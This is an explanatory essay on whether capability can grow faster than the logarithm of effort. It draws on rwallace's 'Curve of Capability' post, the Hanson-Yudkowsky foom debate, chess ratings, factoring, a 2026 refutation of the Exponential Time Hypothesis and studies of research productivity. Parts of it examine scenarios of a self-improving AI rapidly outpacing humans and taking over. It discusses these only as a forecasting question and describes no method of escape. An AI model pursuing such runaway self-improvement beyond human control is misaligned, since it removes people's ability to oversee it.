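# Whether capability can grow faster than the logarithm of effort, and whether such growth can keep accelerating

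## The claim that each doubling of effort buys the same gain

Developing any technology or body of knowledge takes effort, in the form of labour, money or computing power, and yields capability, meaning what the field can then do. Economists call the relation between the two "returns". In most fields returns diminish, so the same amount of work brings smaller gains later than it did early on. How quickly they diminish is important for forecasting a technology that helps to improve itself, because the forecast depends on whether new capability arrives faster than the remaining problems get harder.

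In a 2010 post on the discussion site LessWrong called *The Curve of Capability*, a contributor writing as rwallace proposed as a general rule that each doubling of effort tends to bring the same improvement. The first example was computer memory, which rwallace had upgraded by half a megabyte on an Amiga 500 home computer in the late 1980s and by 2,048 megabytes on a Dell PC some twenty years later. The second upgrade was about four thousand times the size of the first, but the two felt much alike, and rwallace's explanation was that each had doubled the computer's memory.

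Rockets were another case. Between Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled models and the Apollo programme, each qualitatively new achievement took orders of magnitude more energy delivered to the payload, and the workforce grew too, reaching half a million people for Apollo. Software seemed to follow the same rule. A program is noticeably better after two days' work than after one, and after two years than after one, but nobody could tell 366 days' work from 365. Brains seemed to follow it as well. A roundworm has hundreds of neurons, insects have thousands, and vertebrates have millions and then billions, so each step up in ability comes with many times more neurons rather than a fixed number of extra ones.

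From this, rwallace concluded that artificial intelligence will not "foom". The word is an informal term for a fast, self-reinforcing rise in capability, and it originally referred only to such a rise within a single AI project. The post gives only one exception in the record, the jump from apes to humans, which rwallace thought AI could not repeat.

The examples are weak evidence because they are only illustrations, and rwallace fitted no curve to any of them. One commenter suspected confirmation bias. rwallace replied that the examples were deliberately drawn from fields famous for their rate of progress, which if anything biases the sample against the rule. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but a more serious problem is that "a significant difference" between two programs has no unit, so nobody can check whether two such differences are equal. The post's treatment of the atomic bomb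 shows the problem. Nuclear explosives hold about a million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, which looks like a clear violation of the rule. To make the bomb fit, rwallace counted deaths instead. The atomic bomb, which took two billion dollars and the labour of 130,000 people, killed 90,000 to 166,000 people at Hiroshima, while one night's firebombing of Tokyo killed more than 100,000. Deaths may well be the better measure of what a bomb does, but the bomb fitted the rule only after rwallace changed the measure.

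### The argument that rwallace was answering

The worry about self-improving machines is much older than the post. The statistician I. J. Good gave a short version in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) and the best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument leaves open how much harder each improvement is than the last.

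In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull away from everything else within weeks or hours. He thought an AI able to rewrite its own code would either stall or take off, because steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Hanson objected mainly to the speed, which was out of all proportion to earlier growth. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help them build better tools. The team invented a good part of modern computing but came nowhere near taking over anything. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. In a 2011 summary, reproduced in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he still thought it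 quite unlikely that one team could go from tiny to world-dominating within a few weeks. If rwallace's rule is right, the steady progress that Yudkowsky thought improbable is what normally happens.

### Returns to effort, and growth over time

"The same improvement" can mean several things, which the table below illustrates with small numbers. Effort is cumulative, and each column shows the capability reached under a different kind of return.

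| Effort | Logarithmic (add 1 per doubling) | Weak power law (multiply by 1.41) | Proportional power law (multiply by 2) | Steepening (multiply by 2, then 4, 8, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |

Each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to capability under logarithmic returns, but multiplies it by a fixed factor under a power law. In a power law, capability is proportional to effort raised to some power *p*, which is ½ in the third column and 1 in the fourth. Returns are super-logarithmic when capability rises faster with effort than any logarithm does, so every power law with a positive exponent qualifies, however small the exponent. In the last column, the factor grows with each doubling.

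The weak power law has diminishing returns in the everyday sense. The first extra unit of effort adds 0.4, while the eight units between 8 and 16 add only 1.2 in total. So diminishing returns are not necessarily logarithmic. The weak power law and the logarithm are also hard to tell apart over a short range of effort. At 16 units, the weak power law is still behind, at 4 against 5. It overtakes the logarithm somewhere between 32 and 64 units, and at a million units it reaches about 1,000, against 21 for the logarithm.

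The table shows how capability depends on effort, so growth over time also depends on how fast effort rises. If effort doubles every year, capability in the logarithmic column rises by one unit a year, while capability in the proportional column grows exponentially, doubling every year. If effort rises by the same amount each year, growth is linear in the proportional column and keeps slowing in the logarithmic one. Exponential growth in capability over time may therefore reflect high returns to effort, or ordinary returns combined with rapidly increasing effort.

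Exponential growth means a constant percentage growth rate. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. Its most extreme form is singular growth, in which the modelled quantity passes every finite level before a finite date. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical process does this, so any such model must fail before that date.

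People also use "acceleration" to mean either growing absolute gains or a rising percentage growth rate. A quantity that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 gains 10 and then 11, but its growth rate stays at 10 percent, and the same pattern holds for all exponential growth. The argument about foom concerns sustained acceleration in the percentage rate, which means the rate keeps rising through many doublings rather than for only a year or two.

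### Manfred's counterexamples

A commenter called Manfred replied to *The Curve of Capability* with examples of "super-logarithmic" capability. Manfred said that returns on investment are linear at Manfred's own level of wealth, so twice the capital earns twice the income. In vacuum technology, each slight improvement engineers could make had greatly increased the vacuum's usefulness, and Manfred saw "definitely a historical foom" there, although returns have since diminished. Manfred also argued that returns on physical understanding held steady at least as far as standard quantum mechanics, because one discovery leads to another and so many phenomena, including all of chemistry, need a quantum-mechanical explanation. Manfred listed lifespan as well, without explaining it.

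The list is suggestive, but its items do not all measure the same relation. rwallace's rule connects effort with capability. Manfred's remark about vacuum connects the quality of the vacuum with its usefulness, and leaves out how much effort each improvement took. If every step in quality took ten times the work of the one before, usefulness could climb steeply with quality and still rise only logarithmically with effort. Similarly, an extra year of life may be worth about as much as the previous one, but how much medicine it takes to add that year is a separate question. Money is the clearest case, because the input, capital, and the output, income, are measured in the same unit.

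David Gerard, another commenter, answered that most growth curves are sigmoid, so they start out looking like a foom and end in diminishing returns. The standard example is the logistic curve, which describes a population filling a limited habitat. Its percentage growth rate is *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the present size, *K* the ceiling and *r* the rate when the habitat is nearly empty. Absolute gains grow until the population reaches half the ceiling and then shrink, so the first half of the curve looks like acceleration. But the percentage rate, which is what matters to foom, falls from the start.

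Manfred disagreed, replying that sigmoid curves describe things that grow by copying themselves, whereas "capability functions" can take any shape, limited only by the whims of the people who judge usefulness. Manfred was right that capability need not follow a sigmoid. Bacteria stop multiplying when they run out of food, but no theorem says the usefulness of a vacuum pump must level off in the same way. Gerard was also describing growth over time, while Manfred was describing a relation between quality and use. But the reply weakens Manfred's own argument too. If capability is whatever its judges say it is, a judge with different tastes can straighten or flatten any of the four curves, so the counterexamples prove little until somebody fixes the scale.

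A weaker form of Gerard's observation, that steep growth tends to end, still holds, and Manfred had already conceded it in the case of vacuum. That alone does not rule out foom. Another participant in the thread pointed out that the word never implied unlimited progress, only progress too fast for humans to keep up with. Capability could grow a great deal before the curve flattens, because the existence of a limit does not determine how high it is.

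### Two readings of the rule

The most useful objection came from a commenter called Perplexed. To support the rule, rwallace had recalled a finding from manufacturing that each doubling of the number of units a factory has made cuts the cost by a certain amount, which someone else remembered as 20 percent. At that rate, a cost of 100 falls to 80, then 64, then about 51, so each doubling of experience multiplies output per dollar by 1.25. Perplexed noticed that this is a power law, which makes a straight line on a log-log graph, where equal distances on both axes represent equal ratios. The post had seemed to describe a straight line on a semi-log graph, where equal distances represent equal ratios of effort but equal increases in capability. "The same amount" could mean the same percentage or the same absolute amount.

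rwallace chose the percentage: the curve of capability is a straight line on a log-log graph, and chip design, where doublings of input give doublings of output, is perhaps the clearest example. This changes what counts as a refutation. Against the semi-log reading, any one of Manfred's four cases would do if it held up. Against the log-log reading, merely super-logarithmic returns do no damage, since the rule now predicts them. Linear returns on money are a log-log line with a slope of one. Only a curve that bends upward on the log-log graph, like the last column of the table, contradicts the rule as rwallace came to state it.

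The post fits the first reading better. In its chess example, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly fixed number of Elo points (the standard chess rating), which gives a straight line on a semi-log plot, although Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. The same ambiguity appears in current work on AI. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay about how to measure progress, compares a nearly straight graph of a general capability index with an exponential graph of the length of task that models can complete. It treats these two popular graphs as essentially the same graph with a transformed axis.

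When Perplexed asked what observation would count against the rule, rwallace gave a testable answer based on processes whose output is used to improve the process itself. Examples include programming tools, chip design and Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote to revise its own problem-solving rules. If the rule is wrong, at least one such process should show sustained faster-than-exponential improvement; otherwise, steady exponential improvement should remain the best that any of them achieves.

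The prediction that growth will be "exponential at best" is a better test than most such disputes produce, but it does not follow from a straight log-log line, though rwallace assumed it did. If capability sets the pace at which new effort arrives, the result depends on the line's slope. With a slope of one, each doubling of effort needs twice as much work as the last, but doubled capability does that work twice as fast, so the doublings come at equal intervals and growth is exponential. With a slope of two, each doubling of effort quadruples capability, so the next doubling takes half as long as the last. This is the accelerating growth rwallace was arguing against, and it also comes from a straight line. With logarithmic returns, a closed loop could not sustain even exponential growth. The prediction therefore needs a slope of no more than one, which chip design may have but other fields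 need not share.

The evidence available in 2010 could not settle the question. rwallace noted that computers already helped to design their successors and that progress had stayed exponential. Critics in the thread answered that human engineers still did the slowest part of that work, which limited the speed of the whole process. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that Eurisko improved some of its own rules, used them to make a few further changes and then stalled. That fits rwallace's prediction and Yudkowsky's equally well, since Yudkowsky expected a weak self-improver to stall and a strong one to keep going.

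Judging a particular case, whether vacuum or machine intelligence, therefore takes four steps, in this order:

1. Choose the scale of capability, and give a reason for it that does not depend on the shape of the resulting curve.
2. Estimate the returns by setting capability against cumulative effort, not against the calendar, and see whether a doubling of effort adds a fixed amount, multiplies by a fixed factor or multiplies by a growing one.
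3. Check whether the gains feed back into further progress, how strongly, and which parts of the loop do not improve.
4. Find where the growth stops. A steep stretch that covers two doublings and one that covers forty can look identical at the start.

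## Choosing the scale, with examples from computing

Chess shows clearly how much the choice of scale matters, because the same skill can be measured in more than one way. In the Elo rating system, leaving draws aside, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1 of winning. A player who is 400 points ahead therefore wins ten games for every one lost. The rating is a logarithm of the odds, so equal steps in rating multiply the odds by equal factors.

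In rwallace's chess example, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of Elo points. If the gain is 60 points, to use a round figure, each doubling multiplies the program's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^0.15, or about 1.41. That is almost exactly the square root of two, so the odds grow as the square root of computing power. More generally, a gain of *g* points per doubling makes the odds grow as computing power raised to the power *g*/120. A program would have to gain 120 points per doubling for its odds to grow in proportion to its computing power.

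The table shows how such a program would do against its own starting version.

| Computing power | Elo gain | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 60 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 4 | 120 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 16 | 240 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 1,024 | 600 | 32 | 97% |

If computing power doubles every year, the rating climbs in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially and double every two years, and the share of wins levels off as it approaches 100 percent. All three graphs are correct. The two readings of rwallace's rule are also compatible, because the same gain per doubling adds a fixed amount to the Elo rating and multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same point about reports that chess programs improve only linearly. The programs could equally be described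 as improving exponentially, and it is unclear which description is better.

### What a change of scale preserves

Some properties of growth do survive a change of scale. The Forethought paper calls two measures "similar" if either one growing without bound implies that the other does too. Elo and odds are similar in this sense. Suppose a program's odds followed the singular pattern described earlier, with the first doubling taking a year and each later one half as long as the last. Each doubling would add 120 points to its rating, so the rating would pass every finite level by the same date as the odds, at the end of two years. (No real chess program could do this, since a finite computation would solve the game completely.)

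The same change of scale turns exponential growth into linear growth, so if the odds double every year, the rating gains a steady 120 points a year. The change can also turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth, as it does when the odds grow as the exponential of an exponential. A claim that a capability is growing "faster than exponentially" therefore means little without a named scale, whereas a claim of singular growth holds on any similar scale.

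Unlike the odds, the share of games won stays finite. In the imaginary program it rises from 50 percent to 67, 80 and 89, and reaches 100 percent at the end of the two years, exactly when the odds become infinite. Physicists call an infinity that comes from the way they measure a system a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre of the black hole.

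Engineers meet the same problem when they measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose a machine completes 90 percent of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a month. On average it fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, so the mean time between failures is infinite. On a graph, that growth looks like an explosion, even though reliability rose in a straight line and stopped at 100 percent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a popular measure of AI progress, the evaluation group METR's estimate of the length of task that AI systems can complete, somewhat resembles a mean time between failures. If it went to infinity, the systems would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, but they could still lack other abilities, such as learning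 from few examples.

Measures can also fail to be similar because one is narrower than the other. An AI system might in principle gain unlimited computational efficiency but stay mediocre at work that nobody has a clear way to score. Efficiency would then have a singularity and general ability would not, and both graphs could be correct. This failure is harder to spot than the one with reliability, because there is no broad measure of ability with an agreed scale.

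### Fixing the scale before looking at the data

The choice of scale should depend on the decision it will inform. A tournament organiser worried about players secretly using a chess program needs to know whether the program beats the best humans, so the right measure is the share of games it wins against them. A programmer comparing two search methods across many opponents will find Elo more useful, because it separates strong programs whose win rates are all near 100 percent. A bank choosing the length of an encryption key needs to know how large a number an attacker could factor while the secret still matters.

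Researchers should also choose the measure before they see the curve. The atomic bomb would have been better evidence for rwallace's rule if rwallace had decided to count deaths before looking at the energy, and had judged the post's other cases by their effects too. When a measure was chosen late, as often happens with historical data, a fair test is to repeat the analysis with another measure that suits the same decision and see which conclusions change.

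Steady progress can look sudden when it crosses a threshold. A chess program rated 200 points below the world champion would win 24 percent of decisive games against the champion, and one rated 200 points above would win 76 percent. At 60 points per doubling, fewer than seven doublings of computing power separate the two. A spectator would see computers lose for years and then take over quite suddenly, although the returns to computing power had stayed the same. A graph of progress should therefore mark the threshold but keep the same scale. Crossing the threshold may matter more than anything else on the graph, but it does not show that progress has accelerated.

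### New methods in Go and factoring

Even on a fixed scale, the shape of the curve depends on the method, and Go is the clearest case. As rwallace recalled, the strongest Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some could not use extra computing power at all. Chess programs look ahead through moves and replies and score the positions they reach. Go has far more moves to consider, and nobody knew how to write a reliable scoring formula for it.

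Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted from about 2006, avoids this problem by playing many games through to the end, choosing moves partly at random. The program records how often each first move leads to a win, then plays more of its remaining games from the moves that have done well. Faster hardware now helps because more games give better estimates. rwallace reported that by 2010 each doubling of computing power added a roughly constant amount to the rating in Go as well.

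An analyst who measured returns in 2004 would have found that more computing power did nothing for Go programs. That was true of the leading programs of the day, but it would have been useless as a forecast. A switch of method like this can also produce a sudden jump, because the new method can use years of hardware progress that the old programs had left unused. But once the programs have caught up with the available hardware, further gains from computing power require better hardware or more of it.

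Better factoring methods changed the mathematical form of the curve. Trial division, the simplest way to find the prime factors of a number, tests every possible divisor up to the number's square root. A number of *D* digits therefore takes about 10^(*D*/2) divisions. Adding two digits multiplies the work by ten, and each doubling of the running time adds 0.6 of a digit. The largest *D* the method can handle in time *T* thus grows as log *T*.

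The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981, looks instead for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder on division by the number to be factored. For example, when the number to be factored is 1,649, the square of 41 leaves a remainder of 32 and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80 squared. The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 is 17 × 97. On a large number, a computer collects huge quantities of remainders that split into small primes and then searches for a combination whose product is a square.

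The running time of the quadratic sieve grows roughly as an exponential of the square root of *D*, so *D* grows roughly as the square of log *T*. For the number field sieve, developed around 1990, the cube root replaces the square root, and *D* grows roughly as the cube of log *T*. If we ignore smaller factors, squaring the running time, say from a million steps to a trillion, doubles the number of digits under trial division, quadruples it under the quadratic sieve, and multiplies it by eight under the number field sieve.

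The best-known illustration is RSA-129, a 129-digit number. In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* described a new cipher by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, and offered 100 dollars to anyone who could read a message protected by that number. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years, even on a machine that could multiply such large numbers in a nanosecond. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors in April 1994, after some 600 volunteers had run the quadratic sieve on about 1,600 computers for eight months.

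The estimate of 40 quadrillion years was far too high even for 1977. This complicates the usual moral of the story, that algorithms beat hardware, which a commenter on rwallace's post also drew. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's 1978 paper on the cipher gave a formula for the running time of the best method they knew, an unpublished one by Richard Schroeppel. For 129 digits the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 operations, or 19 years on a single machine at a nanosecond each. The volunteers' computers used about 5,000 MIPS-years (a MIPS-year is one year of computing at a million instructions per second), or 1.6 × 10^17 instructions. The two figures count different things, but they are close enough to suggest that most of the apparent gain came from an error in the starting estimate. Most of the real gain over trial division, which would need about 10^64 divisions, came before the challenge appeared.

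By the same formula, doubling the running time extends a 50-digit problem by about 2.4 digits, a 129-digit problem by 3.7 and a 258-digit problem by 5. These returns are super-logarithmic, because equal doublings add more and more digits. They are still weaker than any power law, because the percentage gain from each doubling falls, from about 5 percent at 50 digits to 2 percent at 258. Factoring therefore beats rwallace's rule on the semi-log reading but falls short of it on the log-log reading.

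### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For many other problems, computer scientists suspected that no method could make capability grow faster than the logarithm of effort. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition offers three options, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is false". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so a computer that tries them all can handle one more variable each time the running time doubles. Cleverer algorithms need fewer steps. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, put the record in August 2026 at about 1.307ⁿ steps, which allows about 2.6 more variables per doubling.

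In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that improvements of this kind have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. Under the hypothesis, a computer that runs for *T* steps can be sure of solving problems with at most (log₂ *T*)/*c* variables, so in the long run each doubling of effort adds at most 1/*c* variables. This is a precise conjecture, for one problem, of the semi-log reading of rwallace's rule.

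Two algorithms disproved the hypothesis in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the first, whose core an internal Claude model found on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced the second, which its own model had found independently, on 26 October. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The notation 2^o(*n*) means that the exponent shrinks relative to *n* as *n* grows, and eventually falls below *cn* for every positive constant *c*. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's result as a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

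Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the saving comes from. Anthropic's method turns the problem into one enormous sum over a network in which every point is linked to every other. Each link carries a string of bits, and each point has a table that assigns a number to every combination of strings on its links. Trying every string directly would double the running time with each extra bit. The algorithm instead rewrites the conditions that tie the points together as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which can be evaluated quickly in its own order. It then merges groups of points and repeats the process on the merged network. Each round squares the number of points, which doubles its logarithm, and multiplies the exponent per bit by about 0.71, or one over the square root of two. The exponent per bit therefore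 falls as one over the square root of the logarithm of the number of points, which accounts for the square root in the running time.

The number of variables that the new algorithms can handle in *T* steps grows as log *T* times a factor of at most about √(log log *T*). As *T* rises from 2^100 to 2^200, log *T* doubles, but the extra factor rises by only about 7 percent. On a semi-log graph the curve bends upward, as the refutation requires, but too slightly to see.

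In practice there is no gain. Majdoddin calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm is faster than the best earlier ones. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, the threshold was 2^33,858 conditions, and improvements to the analysis and the algorithm reduced it to about 2^420. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the threshold is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables even after the improvements. Better constants alone would not make the approach practical, because no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can be faster than the earlier ones below about 2^6,000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, but Majdoddin estimated that its threshold is even higher than that of Anthropic's original algorithm.

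*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis with an older and weaker conjecture. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt suggested classifying hard problems by a "power index". A problem of length *L* has a power index of at most α if some algorithm solves it in about 2^(*L*^α) steps. The length solvable in *T* steps then grows at least as fast as log *T* to the power 1/α. For factoring, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent, trial division gives an index of 1, the quadratic sieve ½ and the number field sieve ⅓. Stearns and Hunt conjectured that the index of satisfiability, the general problem of which 3-SAT is a special case, is exactly 1. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because they save less than any fixed power of *n*. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the hardness results that relied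 on the Exponential Time Hypothesis also follow from the older conjecture, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

### What this does to rwallace's explanation

rwallace had explained the curve of capability partly by the belief that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as *n*² or *n*³ steps, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, and a polynomial algorithm for it would give one for all the others.

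The belief is probably true, but it does not support a logarithmic curve. If an algorithm took *n*³ steps, *n* would grow as the cube root of *T*, which is a power law. So if P does not equal NP, power-law returns are impossible on the worst cases of 3-SAT. Growth as the square or cube of log *T* would still be possible, as would any other growth slower than every power law. Only the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis would rule out growth faster than logarithmic, and that hypothesis is false. The log-log reading, which rwallace chose when Perplexed asked, fits the explanation even less well, because a straight upward line on a log-log graph for 3-SAT would mean that P equals NP.

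How much of the explanation still holds depends on which other problems the new algorithms speed up. They give no improvement for Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman, two other famous problems in NP, because translating either into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables, as Fortnow explains. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows one wider consequence, that an ordinary computer can imitate *t* steps of an idealised machine, one that can guess the right choice at every step, in slightly less than exponential time. The saving is again only about the square root of a logarithm in the exponent.

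P versus NP is still open, but an Anthropic model has produced a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart from 1979, and the proof passed a computer check in Lean, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The proof rules out computing the permanent, a sum of products of the entries of a square table of numbers, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size. This result favours hardness, whereas the 3-SAT result went against it. It shows that for some problems, within a fixed set of permitted operations, no new method will ever deliver power-law returns.

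The complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis long before it was refuted, said he felt vindicated in an interview by the news agency AFP, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*. Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. One reason is that engineers already solve many large satisfiability problems with a different method, conflict-driven clause learning, which makes tentative choices, backs out of dead ends and records a new condition each time to avoid repeating the mistake. It can still take exponential time on unlucky inputs, but many practical inputs are much easier than the worst case. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning.

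The gap between worst cases and ordinary ones is a bigger problem for rwallace's explanation than the refutation is. A proof that P differs from NP would guarantee that some inputs stay hard, but those might not be inputs anyone cares about. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was still far from filling in and verifying the details of one of his research papers. Less than five years later, AI models were finding proofs themselves, and in the November post Fortnow asked what people could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they could not already do by other means. None of that progress needed a polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT, so estimates of the returns to effort in a practical field have to come from measurements of that field.

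## Estimating returns to effort, and why they are often logarithmic

To estimate returns, an analyst takes data on output and effort over the same years, counts how many times each doubled, and divides the output doublings by the effort doublings. The result is the returns parameter, the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. It equals the slope of the line on a log-log graph. Dividing the growth rate of output by that of effort gives the same answer, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes this ratio as a standard estimate.

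Computer chips are a convenient example because there are long records of both transistor counts and research effort. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts rose about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, while research effort doubled just over four times, so the returns parameter is about five.

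That calculation uses yearly effort in place of cumulative effort. The substitution is safe if effort has grown at a steady rate for decades, because the two then double equally often. But if the running total starts at zero in 1971, it doubles about eight times between the end of that year and 2014, which roughly halves the estimate.

Research spending is a poor measure of effort because wages rise. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending quadruples, but it would hire 1,000 scientists in either year. Economists call spending divided by a scientist's wage the effective number of researchers. It differs from a headcount because part of the money buys equipment.

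Deciding whose research counts makes a bigger difference. Stanford's business school reported in 2017 that an earlier version of the same study had found a 78-fold rise in chip research. The rise is only eightfold if each company's research is weighted by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors.

| Rise in research effort | Doublings of effort | Transistor doublings per doubling of effort |
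|---|---|---|
| 78-fold | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 18-fold | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 8-fold | 3.0 | 6.7 |

The estimate doubles from the top row to the bottom, but even the lowest figure is far above one.

Chips are also an unrepresentative field, since economists study them because they improved so much. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that an economist working a century or two earlier would have had to study mechanical gears or electromechanical relays, with no way of knowing that transistors would replace them. Sampling famous successes overstates typical returns, while following one technology to the end of its life understates them, because it misses the gains from whatever comes next.

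The most common error is to estimate returns from a graph of growth over time alone. The curve for transistors would look the same with a returns parameter of only one if research effort had also doubled every two years.

### What "harder to find" means

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth in capability per effective researcher, and estimate how quickly it falls as capability rises. If research productivity is proportional to *A*^(−β), where *A* is capability, then *A* grows as cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, so the returns parameter is 1/β. The table gives figures from the study's *Online Appendix* (2019), in a version that adjusts for a decline in the average graduate's talent as more people went to college.

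| Output | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Returns parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Productivity of US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | −5.2% to −8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 | 0.16 to 0.26 |

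Research productivity fell in every series except cotton, where it rose by about 2 percent a year under the broader of two measures of research.

In this framework, ideas count as "getting harder to find" whenever β is above zero. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, so capability is an exponential function of cumulative effort. Effort of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would give capability of 1, 2, 8, 128 and 32,768. Every power law, however steep, falls short of exponential returns, so chips can be the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find and still have returns far above logarithmic.

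Most criticism of the study concerns its choice of benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, questions why this specification should be the benchmark. Guzey and colleagues show that chip researchers became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014 if an idea is whatever adds a fixed percentage to the transistor count, but about 64,000 times more productive if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues conceded that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title. The objection is a good one against the word "ideas", but it does not affect the returns parameter, because that parameter compares transistors with researchers and needs no unit for an idea.

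Crop yields are weak evidence about the shape of returns because they only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, and over one doubling a logarithm, a weak power law and a straight line all fit about equally well. Clancy notes that from 1980 to 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Bloom's side of the argument emphasizes that the growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 percent, while the critics emphasize that the yearly gains did not shrink. Under logarithmic returns, constant yearly effort should bring shrinking gains, so the steady gains are slightly better than the logarithm predicts. But 28 years is too short to settle whether returns are logarithmic, given the many decades of breeding that came before.

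The figure for the whole economy is the least reliable. It measures output by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Total factor productivity depends on recessions and shifts between industries as well as on technology. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

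They also argue that progress comes mostly from new fields, so diminishing returns within each old one may not matter. Bloom and colleagues had tried to account for this by studying firms, which can move to the most profitable technology, and found the same decline. Clancy reports similar results for firms in China and Germany, and concludes that steady percentage progress has needed growing effort almost everywhere researchers have looked. Clancy adds that part of the cause may be how institutions fund and reward research, in which case measured returns understate what the same effort could achieve.

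Estimates from other methods vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates of how strongly the production of new ideas depends on the existing stock of ideas, with exponents from 0.02 to 1.44. With an exponent of 1, a constant research force could sustain constant percentage growth, and above 1 it could sustain accelerating growth, so the published estimates are compatible with nearly every position in the foom debate.

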